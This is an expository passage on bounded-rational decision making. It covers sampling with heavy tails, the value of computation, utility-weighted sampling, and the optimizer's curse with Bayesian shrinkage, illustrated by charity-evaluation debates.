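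Broadie and colleagues tested the result by simulating two systems with a ν of 3. They divided the draws in five ways, from 10:90 to 90:10, and in every case the chance of error eventually fell like n^(−2). It fell at the same rate when they gave the second system a lighter tail, with a ν of 5. How the agent divides its draws therefore matters much less than with light tails, provided every option gets a fixed share. The division can still change the chance of error by a constant factor. *Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization of Heavy-tailed Systems* (Blanchet, Liu and Zwart, 2008) gives sharper estimates that suggest how to choose the division when the tails are similar.

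Small samples may not reveal the problem. The proof by Broadie and colleagues uses a theorem under which the chance of a large error is at first close to what it would be under a normal distribution, and the tail of the outcome distribution determines it only for larger deviations. An agent whose mistakes become rarer at the rate expected under a normal distribution over the first few hundred draws cannot assume this will continue.

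Heavy tails are more dangerous when there are many options, because at least one poor option is likely to get an extreme draw. Li, Fan and Hong (2025), in *UCB for Large-Scale Pure Exploration*, report that methods designed for normal outcomes have sometimes worked well on heavy-tailed problems with fewer than 20 options, but lost much of their accuracy with about 500. They studied methods that add a bonus to each option's current average and always draw next from the option with the highest total. An option's bonus shrinks as it gets more draws, and at the end the agent picks the option it has drawn most often. If the variances stay below a common limit and the best option's lead does not shrink as options are added, a budget proportional to the number of options keeps the chance of a correct choice from falling to zero. The guarantee is modest, but it covers many heavy-tailed distributions.

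### Why a sample cannot guarantee the sign

If the outcomes have no upper limit, an agent cannot in general avoid these problems by drawing until the sample shows that the sign is safe, as Glynn and Juneja proved in their 2018 paper. Suppose a rule keeps the chance of a wrong choice below some level under one half for every pair of options with light-tailed, unlimited outcomes. Then the average number of draws it takes from the worse option must be infinite, even for pairs that are easy to tell apart, and even if the agent knows that the gap is at least a certain size.

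Suppose B is better than A. Now change A slightly, by giving a tiny probability to an enormously valuable outcome, so that A becomes better. If the probability is small enough, a sample of any given size will almost certainly look the same before and after the change. A rule that stops and chooses B in the first case will therefore usually choose B in the second, where it is wrong. The agent can't rule out the second case by drawing more samples, because however many it draws, it could have missed an outcome with a still smaller probability.

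The result is consistent with exponential convergence, which holds for each of these light-tailed pairs. The rate depends on the pair and can be as slow as we like, and the agent does not know the rate for its own pair. Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn (2019), in *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for General Distributions*, connect the theorem to Bahadur and Savage's 1956 result that there is no effective test of whether an average is zero if all we know is that the average exists.

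Guarantees become possible again if the agent knows a limit on the outcomes. Suppose the difference between two actions is never more than b in either direction, and D is at least d in size. By a standard inequality that Glynn and Juneja use, the chance of a wrong sign is at most δ after

n = (2b²/d²) × ln(1/δ)

draws. In the umbrella problem, b is 5 and d is 1, so 231 draws guarantee a chance of error of 1% or less. The normal formula gives about 130, so here the guarantee costs less than twice as much.

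The formula can require far more draws than necessary. In the example with the rare state, b is 10 million and d is 9, and the formula requires about 11 trillion draws, although 4.6 million would be enough. It requires so many because it has to cover every pair of actions within the limit, including pairs that differ by 10 million in one direction or the other on every draw, which would need nearly 7 trillion draws.

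The agent doesn't need a limit on individual outcomes if it knows a limit on the average of their squares. It can then cap the outcomes by replacing every value above some level u with u. If outcomes are never negative and their average square is at most c, capping lowers an action's expected utility by at most c/(4u). The agent can choose u large enough that this loss cannot reverse the order, then use the formula for bounded outcomes. Agrawal and colleagues developed a more refined method for such cases, which needs close to the fewest possible draws when the permitted chance of error is very small.

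All these limits have to come from outside the sample. A statistician testing an unfamiliar machine may have none, but a bounded agent samples from its own probabilities and utilities, so it may be able to work out some limits before drawing any outcomes. For example, it may be able to tell that no summer could cost the farm more than the farm is worth. A guarantee for every possible case is also arguably more than a sensible agent needs. An agent with definite beliefs about how common extreme outcomes are can accept a low chance of error averaged over those beliefs. A finite number of draws is then enough, but the agent's confidence in the sign is only as reliable as its beliefs about outcomes it has never seen.

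### Easy to sample, hard to compute

Rare outcomes also explain how sampling can be easy when computing expected utility is hard. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use the example of building a sandcastle in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. Digging a moat succeeds half the time. Building the castle succeeds half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. Digging once and then building once therefore produces a castle with probability 3/8, whereas building twice without digging produces one with probability 7/16.

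Anyone can simulate such a plan with a few coin tosses, and a computer can do the same with hundreds of propositions instead of two. Yet Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a plan's chance of success is above a given threshold is PP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class PP. This class contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast program with random coin tosses can answer correctly more than half the time. The program may be right only slightly more than half the time, so a question in PP can still be impractical to answer.

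A typical PP question is whether a logical formula is true for more than half of the possible true/false settings of its variables, as *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) explains. The related class #P contains counting problems, such as finding exactly how many settings make the formula true.

Suppose a formula contains fifty propositions and all 2^50 combinations of truth values are equally likely. Action A yields 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, and B yields one half for certain. Let D be A's expected utility minus B's. The sign of D shows whether the formula is true in more than half of the combinations, which is the PP question, and the value of D gives the number of combinations in which it is true. If the formula is true in just one combination more than half, D is 1/2^50, and the agent would need more than 10^30 samples to reduce the chance of getting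 the sign wrong to 1%.

An agent that could always find the sign could also find the value by the halving method described earlier. It would replace B's sure payoff of one half with other sure payoffs, and 51 comparisons would identify the exact count. More generally, a fast program with instant answers to PP questions could solve exactly the same problems as one with instant answers to #P questions, so in the worst case finding the sign is essentially as hard as finding the value. *The Complexity of Campaigning* (2017) proves that calculating a voter's expected utility in a logical model of elections is as hard as any problem in #P, because two such calculations are enough to count the solutions of any formula.

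In the example with the formula, the hard cases are near ties, so an agent that gets the sign wrong loses almost nothing. A small change to the utilities makes the loss much larger. Let A yield 2^51 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, and let B yield 1 for certain. If exactly one combination makes the formula true, A has an expected utility of 2 and D is 1. If it is never true, D is −1. To choose correctly, the agent has to find out whether any combination makes the formula true, and random draws will almost never find the combination if there is only one. A guarantee that D is at least 1 in size does not help, because σ may be tens of millions of times larger.

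The agent can sometimes simplify the problem by ignoring inputs that don't affect the choice, but identifying them may be hard. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proved that checking whether one input can be removed without ever changing which action is best can be as hard as proving that a logical puzzle has no solution, even with only two actions. The check can be fast if the agent already knows of some structure in the problem, such as a symmetry or a way to divide it into independent parts.

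## Choosing what to compute and when to stop

Every calculation takes time, including drawing another sample, so a bounded agent has to decide which calculations to do and when to stop. If it only needs to choose between A and B, another calculation can help only by changing its choice.

### The value of a computation

Suppose the agent estimates that A's expected utility is 3 higher than B's. One more calculation would raise or lower this gap by 5 with equal probability, and the delay would reduce utility by 0.5. If the gap grows to 8, the agent chooses A, as it would have done anyway. If the gap falls to −2, the agent switches to B and gains 2. The calculation therefore gains 1 on average, or 0.5 after subtracting the loss from delay. If A were ahead by 6, the gap would end at 11 or 1, and the agent would choose A either way. The calculation would then gain nothing, although the agent would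 learn just as much about the difference between A and B.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a theory of thinking on this idea in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of a computation's value, which is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs the computation and then continues in the best way, minus the utility lost by performing all the computations involved. The agent should stop when no computation has a positive value. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good proposed it independently. Good proposed it as a way to control a chess program's search.

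The possible changes in the gap have to average zero. An agent that expected a calculation to raise A's lead should raise its estimate of the lead now. If the change is normally distributed with standard deviation τ, and A leads by m, the calculation's expected gain before costs is

gain = τ × φ(m/τ) − m × Φ(−m/τ)

This is about 0.4τ when the two actions are level, 0.08τ when the lead equals τ, and less than 0.01τ when the lead is twice τ. A small lead is therefore not enough to justify more thought. If the agent already knows that two actions are almost equally good, τ is small, and so is the most it could gain from thinking further.

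### Looking only one step ahead

An agent that judges each calculation as if it were the last saves effort but can stop too early. Suppose A again leads B by 6, but the agent can do up to two calculations. Each reduces utility by 0.5 and is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by 5. The first calculation alone cannot change the choice, so an agent that looks one step ahead stops immediately. But half the time the first calculation would reduce the lead to 1. The second would then be worth doing, because half the time it would put B ahead by 4, for an average net gain of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The first calculation therefore has an expected net gain of 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.25.

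Hay and colleagues prove that looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop calculating too early, but never too late. When the agent stops, stopping is sure to be the best policy if looking one step ahead would also make it stop after every possible series of further results.

They also prove that the best policy's average number of calculations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per calculation. Suppose A succeeds half the time, and B's success rate is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. Knowing B's success rate would be worth 1/12, because half the time the agent could switch from A to B and raise its chance of success from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 1/6. If each simulation of B lowers utility by 0.001, the agent should run at most 83 simulations on average.

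In a particular case, however, the agent may rightly run many more. After one success and one failure, the evidence about B is balanced, as it was at the start. The agent cannot recover the time it has already spent, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is. Each pair of simulations that starts from balanced evidence has a four in nine chance of cancelling in this way. The agent therefore has no fixed number of simulations after which it should always stop, and it can end up spending more time on a decision than the decision was worth.

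The best calculation to do can also depend on the value of an action it doesn't evaluate. In another of their examples, the first action is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability, and finding out either value subtracts 0.2 from the agent's utility. If a third action is known to be worth 0, the agent should investigate the first action, for a net gain of 0.05. If the third is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, for a net gain of 0.2, because it can fall back on the third if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25.

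Hay and colleagues tested the approach in the board game Go. Programs of the time chose moves by simulating many ways the game might continue, using a method called UCT to decide which moves to simulate. UCT's rule comes from the problem of playing slot machines, where every trial of a bad machine loses money. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so UCT simulates moves that look poor too rarely. The rule also doesn't determine when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues instead used an upper bound on the value of simulating each available move, and saved unused simulations for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per move on a small board, their program won 64% of its games against UCT. The advantage was smaller with far fewer or far more simulations, because stopping early is risky when simulations are scarce, and the saved simulations add little when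 they are plentiful.

### Reasoning about how to reason

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. The agent with a lead of 6 had to consider what it would do after each possible result, and it could have asked first whether that was worth the time. Answering that question takes time too, so the agent faces a regress. Horvitz and Breese point out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that effort an agent spends reasoning about its reasoning is no longer available for solving the problem.

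Planning which simulations to run can take a lot of computation. For a choice between an action with a known success rate and one with an unknown rate, Hay and colleagues show how to find the best simulation policy in time proportional to 1/c², where c is the utility lost by running one simulation. If c is ten times smaller, the planning takes a hundred times as long. They recommend this planning only when c is large or the decision is critical.

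One answer to the regress is to evaluate the agent's whole program instead of each step. An essay on the website Edge describes this standard, called bounded optimality, as optimising the algorithm that chooses the action, not the action itself. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) gives a mathematical version, in which the decision maker chooses a program M and its expected utility is, in slightly simplified form,

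EU(M) = sum, over all situations s, of p(s) × u(s, M's output in s, M's computing cost in s)

Suppose an agent often faces choices like the first example, where it can do one calculation. The lead is 3 in half of these choices and 6 in the other half, and checking which it is reduces the agent's utility by 0.1. The table shows how much three programs gain compared with acting immediately.

| Program | Lead of 3 | Lead of 6 | Average |
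|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always calculate | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Check the lead, and calculate only if it is 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.15 |

The third program is best. If checking lowered utility by 0.3 instead of 0.1, the program's average would be −0.05, and the agent would do better not to reason about its reasoning. Scoring a program requires no further level of reasoning, because the score already subtracts the utility lost to the program's thinking.

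Somebody still has to find a good program, which can be harder than making any one decision. The search is worth the effort for a designer because the program will make many decisions, and learning or evolution can also spread that effort over many decisions. An agent facing a single unfamiliar choice can't justify the search, and a program that is best on average may handle that choice badly. Bounded optimality is therefore more useful for judging methods than for choosing an agent's next action. In practice, designers often settle for a simple method. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions systems that choose how precisely to calculate, and spend more effort when more is at stake.

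### Dividing a fixed effort among actions

Sometimes the total effort is fixed and the agent only has to divide it. A rule called optimal computing budget allocation, published in 2000, gives most of the draws to actions whose order is hard to settle. Let b be the action that currently looks best, δ_i the amount by which action i trails it, σ_i the standard deviation of i's outcomes, and N_i the number of draws i receives. For every action other than b,

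N_i is proportional to (σ_i/δ_i)²

and the leader receives

N_b = σ_b × √(sum, over the other actions, of (N_i/σ_i)²)

Suppose A, B and C have estimated expected utilities of 10, 9 and 7, each with a standard deviation of 3. B trails A by 1 and C trails it by 3, so B should get nine times as many draws as C. Out of 120 draws, A and B get about 57 each and C gets 6. A needs many draws because every other action is compared with it. If C's standard deviation were 9, C would be as hard to separate from A as B is, and the rule would give 41 draws to A and 39 to each of the others.

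In practice, the agent has to estimate the gaps and standard deviations as it goes. *A Case Study for Optimal Dynamic Simulation Allocation in Ordinal Optimization* (Chen, He and Fu, 2004) tested the rule with three options and 120 draws, starting with ten draws of each option. In the first test, the best option had no noise and the other two were equally good and equally noisy. In the second, all three were noisy and their averages differed. The table below shows how often each method found the best option.

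| Method | Best option has no noise | All options noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 64.0% | 77.2% |
| Best division fixed in advance, using the true averages | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Rule applied once, after the first ten draws of each | 76.4% | 77.8% |
| Rule applied again after every five draws | 82.6% | 80.8% |

A rule that updated the division of draws as results came in beat even the best fixed division, which relied on information no real agent would have. If a few lucky draws make a poor option look good, the rule gives it more draws, which usually reveal the mistake. But if unlucky draws make the best option look bad, the rule may give it too few draws to correct the estimate. That could not happen in the first test, which may partly explain why the rule helped much less in the second.

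The rule is designed to make a wrong choice unlikely, regardless of how much utility it would lose. Gao and Shi (2014), in *An Optimal Opportunity Cost Selection Procedure for a Fixed Number of Designs*, instead minimise an upper bound on the expected loss. They multiply the chance that each inferior option appears better than the best one by the utility that choosing it would lose, and sum the results. Compared with the first rule, this shifts some effort towards options that would lose more utility if chosen by mistake. In two simulated problems with ten options each, their method had a lower expected loss than equal division and two rules designed for normally distributed outcomes. With a very large budget, the two rules divide effort almost identically, because the chances of error then differ far more than the losses do.

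### When one sample is enough

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked in *One and Done?* how many samples an agent should draw if it faces many small decisions and sampling delays the next one. In their basic model, one of two actions is correct. The action more likely to be correct has probability p of being so, and each sample favours that action with the same probability. The agent doesn't know p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, and it chooses the action that most of its samples favour.

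An agent that guesses at random is right half the time. One sample raises this to 67% and three samples to 70%. Unlimited sampling would reach only 75%, so the first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement. If p is close to 1, one sample almost always gives the right answer, and if p is close to 0.5, no amount of sampling helps much. Extra samples are most useful when p is around 0.7.

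Suppose a correct choice gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, carrying out a choice takes five seconds, and drawing a sample takes one second. An agent that draws one sample per choice gains on average a third of a point every six seconds, or 3.3 points a minute. With three samples it gains 0.4 points every eight seconds, or 3 a minute. Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best in this model whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. If a wrong choice loses nothing and a sample takes as long as an action, the agent should guess without sampling. Letting the agent stop early when its first samples agree hardly changes the average number it should draw.

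These results assume that the agent can use the time it saves on more decisions of the same kind. A farmer choosing next year's crop has no equally important decisions waiting, so the argument gives the farmer little reason to hurry. The model also implies that an agent should sample more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues looked for this pattern in 25 experiments where people repeatedly predicted which of two options would pay off. They estimated the number of samples from how consistently people chose the better option, and found a correlation of 0.61 between that number and the stakes (both on logarithmic scales). The experiments differed in many other ways, and people may have chosen more consistently for some reason other than sampling more.

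The model also treats all correct choices as equally good and all mistakes as equally bad. Vul and colleagues use Russian roulette as an example where this assumption fails. A single sample has a five-in-six chance of showing the player surviving and enjoying a small thrill, so an agent that relied on one sample would usually play. They suggest sampling high-stakes outcomes more often than they would actually occur.

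### Sampling extreme outcomes more often

In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) develop this idea into a method called utility-weighted sampling. They calculate that an agent sampling outcomes by their probability would need 51 draws to turn down Russian roulette at least 99.99% of the time, while an agent using their method would need only one.

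Let d(w) be the difference between the utilities of A and B in state w. Instead of drawing states with their real probabilities p(w), the agent draws them with other probabilities q(w), and multiplies each difference by p(w)/q(w) to correct for this. The average of p(w)d(w)/q(w) is still D, because a state that comes up twice as often as it should counts half as much each time. But the variance of a single draw is now

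variance = sum, over all states, of p(w)²d(w)²/q(w) − D²

Let S be the sum of p(w)|d(w)| over all states. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance is at least S² − D², and it reaches this minimum when q(w) is proportional to p(w)|d(w)|. Every corrected draw is then either +S or −S, which removes the variation in magnitude that causes much of the noise in ordinary sampling.

For the farmer choosing between the new crop and the usual one, the contributions to D were +8, −6, −5 and −4, so S is 23 and D is −7. The farmer should consider a dry summer in 8/23, or 35%, of draws, although only one summer in ten is dry. This reduces the variance of a draw from 936 to 480. After ten draws, the farmer picks the wrong crop about 17% of the time, compared with 23% with ordinary sampling.

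With only one draw, however, ordinary sampling is better for the farmer. It gives the wrong sign only when it draws a dry summer, which happens 10% of the time, while the weighted method gives the wrong sign 35% of the time. The weighted method minimises variance, which does not always make a wrong sign less likely. But ordinary sampling can be wrong almost every time if a rare outcome reverses the order of the actions, whereas a weighted draw favours the better action with probability (1 + |D|/S)/2, which is always more than half.

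An agent that knew S and the ideal q exactly would already have worked out every term, and would not need to sample. Lieder and colleagues suggest that human memory provides an approximation. If more extreme experiences leave stronger memories, they come to mind more often without any calculation. The agent still doesn't know S, so it divides by the sum of the weights it has used. With n draws, this gives

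estimate of D = (draws favouring A − draws favouring B) / (sum of 1/|d| over the n draws)

This estimate is biased when n is small. In a version of Russian roulette where surviving is worth 1 and dying −1 billion, playing has an expected utility of about −167 million. A single draw will almost certainly be the death, which makes the estimate −1 billion, six times the true value. The squared bias falls in proportion to 1/n² and the variance only to 1/n, so the bias soon matters less than the variance as n grows. The bias also affects only the size of the estimate, because the sign depends on which action does better in more of the draws. An agent that only has to choose can therefore count the draws in which each action does better.

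In one example, a person can take $1 for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1. The gamble is worth $9 on average. A person who imagines two outcomes by utility-weighted sampling and counts how many favour each option takes the gamble 84% of the time. If the two outcomes were drawn according to their probabilities instead, the person would take it only 19% of the time, because both would usually be losses.

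Several experiments suggest that people do something similar. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and analysed the answers of the 78 who passed attention checks. These participants overestimated the number of murders by a factor of about 159, but underestimated how many people had moved home by about half. Across 37 events, the more extreme participants judged an event to be, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency (correlation 0.46). But the extreme events also tended to be rare, and people may overestimate rare events for other reasons.

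A 2014 experiment by Christopher Madan and colleagues avoids this problem. Participants repeatedly chose between doors. Some doors were equally likely to give nothing or an extreme result, such as winning or losing 40 points. Afterwards, people tended to recall the extreme results first and overestimated how often they had occurred.

The theory also predicts choices between gambles fairly well. On 60 problems from a prediction tournament, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for cumulative prospect theory, a leading psychological account of risky choice. The two best models did better, with errors of about 0.012. The theory also offers an explanation for why people often put a higher price on a risky gamble than on a safe one and then choose the safe one. It implies that people should concentrate on a gamble's extreme outcomes when pricing it on its own, but on the cases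 where two gambles differ most when choosing between them.

These results fit the theory but do not show that memory favours extreme events because doing so improves decisions. People also cannot recall an outcome they have never experienced or heard of, however much it would matter.

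## Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates

When an agent stops calculating, it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. That estimate will be too high on average, even if the method that produced it is unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in their 2006 article, where they also defined an option's true value as the value an unlimited analysis would find.

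### Why the highest estimate is too high

An action can come top because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, and an agent that picks the top action favours both. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let t(i) be the true value of action i and v(i) its estimate. Let k be the action with the highest estimate and b the action that is really best. Then v(k) is at least v(b), because the agent chose k, and t(k) is at most t(b), because b is best. Subtracting gives

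v(k) − t(k) ≥ v(b) − t(b)

The estimates do not affect which action is b, so the right-hand side is the error in an unbiased estimate for a fixed action, and its average is zero. The left-hand side is the amount by which the agent overestimates the utility of the action it chose. The average overestimate is therefore at least zero, and it is above zero if another action's estimate ever beats b's. The errors need not be normal, independent or equal in size.

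Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values were evenly spaced and whose estimates had independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives results from their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). Expected disappointment is the average amount by which the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
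|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment grows with the number of options, because more estimates give more chances of a large error. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, calculate that with equally good options it averages 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.74 for fifteen. Error shared by all the options does not contribute, because it shifts every estimate by the same amount. With three equally good options, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.75 would lower the expected disappointment from 0.85 to 0.42.

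Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also studied 5,610 transport infrastructure decisions made between 2000 and 2014, in which costs exceeded the estimates by a total of $2.77 billion. They attribute only about 24% of the total to biased estimates and the rest to the selection of projects whose costs happened to look low, although such overruns are usually explained by optimism and deliberate understatement. The split depends on their statistical model, since nobody finds out what the rejected alternatives would have cost.

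### Inflated forecasts and wrong choices

An inflated forecast and a wrong choice are different harms, and either can occur without the other. When the three options are equally good, the forecast is too high by 0.85 on average, but no choice could be wrong. Now suppose A is worth 10 but the agent estimates it at 7, while B is worth 8 and the agent estimates it correctly. The agent chooses B and gets what it expected, but it would have gained 2 more from A.

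Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two harms with an identity:

disappointment = (highest estimate − true value of best option) + regret

Disappointment is the highest estimate minus the chosen option's true value. It is the sum of the highest estimate minus the best option's true value, and regret, which is the best option's true value minus the chosen option's. In Smith and Winkler's simulation with a gap of 1, the first part averages about 0.22 and regret about 0.32, so disappointment averages about 0.54. The original 2006 article gave the disappointment as 0.22. Its figures for other gaps are also close to the first part, so the faulty simulation seems to have subtracted the best option's value from the highest estimate instead of the chosen option's.

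Berman and colleagues simulated experiments that compare treatments, and found that the best method depends on its purpose. The uncorrected averages were best for keeping regret low, but they forecast well only when the treatments differed a lot. When the treatments were similar, choosing with one part of the data and forecasting with another worked better. Errors in the second part do not affect the choice, so they do not inflate the forecast. However, splitting the data leaves the agent with less of it for choosing.

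Andrew Gelman (2026), in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, also stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast and does not mean the optimizer is deciding badly. He considers a decision tree in which chance determines which of several choices an agent will face. If the agent takes the highest estimate at each choice and averages these estimates, it will overestimate the value of the whole tree.

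Using the highest of several noisy estimates as the value of a later choice can make an earlier choice go wrong. Suppose a farmer can rent a field for 0.5 and grow one of three crops there, each worth 0. If the farmer's estimates of the crops' values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is above 0.5 about two thirds of the time. The farmer then rents the field and loses 0.5, whichever crop they grow.

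### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the result of a calculation as evidence about an action's true value, and to combine it with what the agent expected before calculating. Suppose the agent's earlier beliefs about the true value t follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. This is the agent's prior. The estimate v has a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation s. By Bayes' theorem, the probability density of t given v is proportional to

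exp(−(t − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(v − t)²/2s²)

The exponents add up to a quadratic in t, so the result is another normal distribution. Its mean is at its peak, where (t − m)/τ² = (v − t)/s². Solving for t gives

corrected estimate = m + w × (v − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The weight w is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

If all the options have the same prior and error size, they also have the same w. Shrinkage then lowers the top forecast but leaves the options in the same order, so the agent makes the same choice.

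Correction can change which action ranks highest when the estimates' errors differ in size. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. One action has an estimate of 10 whose error has a standard deviation of 10, so w is 25/125 = 0.2 and the corrected estimate is 2. Another has an estimate of 6 whose error has a standard deviation of 2, so w is 25/29, or about 0.86, and the corrected estimate is about 5.2. The first action is ahead by 4 before the correction and behind by about 3.2 after it. If the prior is right and the errors are independent, the second action has about a 74% probability of being better.

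The blog post *The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal, 2026) simulates this problem with thirty charities, fifteen with good evidence behind them and fifteen speculative. Both groups' true effects came from the same distribution, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative charities. A speculative charity had the highest raw estimate 93% of the time, yet always funding the top well-evidenced charity would have saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinkage multiplied the well-evidenced estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. A well-evidenced charity then had the highest estimate 90% of the time, and choosing by the corrected estimates saved the most lives.

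### When the correction improves the choice

If the prior and the error sizes are right, choosing by corrected estimates does at least as well on average as any other way of using the same estimates. An action's corrected estimate is its average true value over all the cases in which the agent would get the same set of estimates. The action with the highest corrected estimate therefore does at least as well, on average in those cases, as any other action, including the one with the highest raw estimate. This holds for every set of estimates, so it also holds on average over all of them. The average disappointment is zero, because the chosen action's corrected estimate equals its average true value.

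If the prior is right, choosing the highest of the corrected estimates does not bring back the optimizer's curse. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) objected that it should, since the correction only produces new estimates. But the corrected estimates are already based on everything the agent knows, so the agent learns nothing about their errors by picking the highest.

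The correction must account for results the agent never sees. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, give the example of a company that tests one change to its product several times and estimates the effect only from the tests that went well. Shrinking the average of those tests is not enough, because the other tests are also evidence about the change.

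The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. Suppose the prior in the earlier example should have had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 5. The correct estimates are then 8 for the first action and about 5.9 for the second, so an agent that used 5 would choose the second action and lose about 2.1 on average. The first action ranks higher once the standard deviation exceeds about 11.8. It also ranks higher if the standard deviation stays at 5 but the prior mean rises above about 4.8, because the noisy estimate then shrinks towards a higher figure. When all the options share one prior and one error size, a wrong prior makes the forecast wrong but cannot change which option ranks highest.

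### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used shrinkage to criticise donors who rank charities by rough calculations of the good each charity does per dollar. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he objected that such rankings treat a guess and a well-tested estimate alike.

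Suppose a new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

Karnofsky then applies the normal formula to extravagant claims. Suppose the prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a very rough estimate of X has an error of X. The corrected estimate is

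X/(X² + 1)

This is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10, and about 0.01 when X is 100. When X is above 1, a larger claim of this kind makes the action look worse. Karnofsky warns that donors who multiply a rough estimate by 1% to be cautious may still be far too optimistic. Under this formula, multiplying an estimate of 100 by 1% still leaves it a hundred times too high.

He did not recommend applying the formula to real charities, because he thought people could rarely write down a reasonable prior. He preferred to rely partly on intuition and to give more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis supported. The philosopher Toby Ord commented that this counts against treating a raw estimate as if it were an expected value, not against maximising expected value.

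Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the result depends on the prior. He started with an estimate that some charities save a life for $100 and assumed that this puts them in the top 5%. A typical charity then spends about $4,500 to save a life if the costs of the middle 95% of charities range over a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they range over a factor of ten. Donors who disagree about that range will also disagree about how far to shrink the same estimate.

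### The reply

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013) replies to Karnofsky and defends charities that try to prevent human extinction. Rough calculations often give enormous values for these charities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, funded the paper.

Kaas accepts that a prior can outweigh a high estimate. He imagines a charity whose value is 0 with probability 0.4999, 1 with probability 0.5, and 100 with probability 0.0001. An analysis gives the correct value half the time and otherwise gives one of the three values at random. If the analysis gives 100, the charity's expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54.

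Kaas mainly objects that Karnofsky's normal prior is far too confident. It makes a true value of 10 about 10²² times less likely than a value near 0, which is roughly as extreme as the odds against tossing 73 heads in a row. Kaas imagines a coin that always lands heads if enormous benefits are achievable and is fair otherwise. Someone who would start to believe in such benefits after a few dozen heads in a row does not hold so extreme a prior. He also cites Carl Shulman's observation that vaccinations in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending on saving lives in rich countries. A normal prior would make such large differences nearly impossible.

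The result changes a great deal if the prior has a heavy tail. In one of Kaas's examples, the chance that a charity saves at least X lives per million dollars falls like X^(−1.5). Before any evidence, saving 100,000 lives is then a thousand times less likely than saving 1,000, but would do a hundred times as much good. Weighted by the good done, the larger claim starts at only a tenfold disadvantage, which somewhat better evidence could overcome.

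Kaas also warns against counting the prior twice. An analyst who has lowered a figure because it seemed too good to be true has already applied some shrinkage. If the analyst in the earlier example had reduced 10 to 2, a reader who treated the 2 as a raw estimate with an error of 10 would reduce it again to 0.4. According to titotal, GiveWell already multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from one experiment, so correcting its estimates again for the same lucky result would be the same mistake.

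Kaas's reply refutes the claim that a larger estimate with a proportionally larger error should always count for less, a claim that depends on the normal prior. But the reply does not justify ranking charities by raw estimates, and Kaas does not think donors must support whichever charity gives the largest estimate. Karnofsky, whom Kaas quotes, thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. In Kaas's example the probability does fall faster, but still slowly enough that ordinary evidence can compensate.

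### Learning the prior from other estimates

An agent that has estimated many similar actions can use those estimates to find a prior. The estimates differ partly because the true values differ and partly because of error. If the estimates have a variance of 125 and their errors have a variance of 100, the true values have a variance of about 25. *SAGE* (2026) applies this method to a program that repeatedly tests changes to a language model's instructions and keeps the change with the largest measured improvement. The errors were larger than the real differences between changes, so the method substantially reduced the measured improvements.

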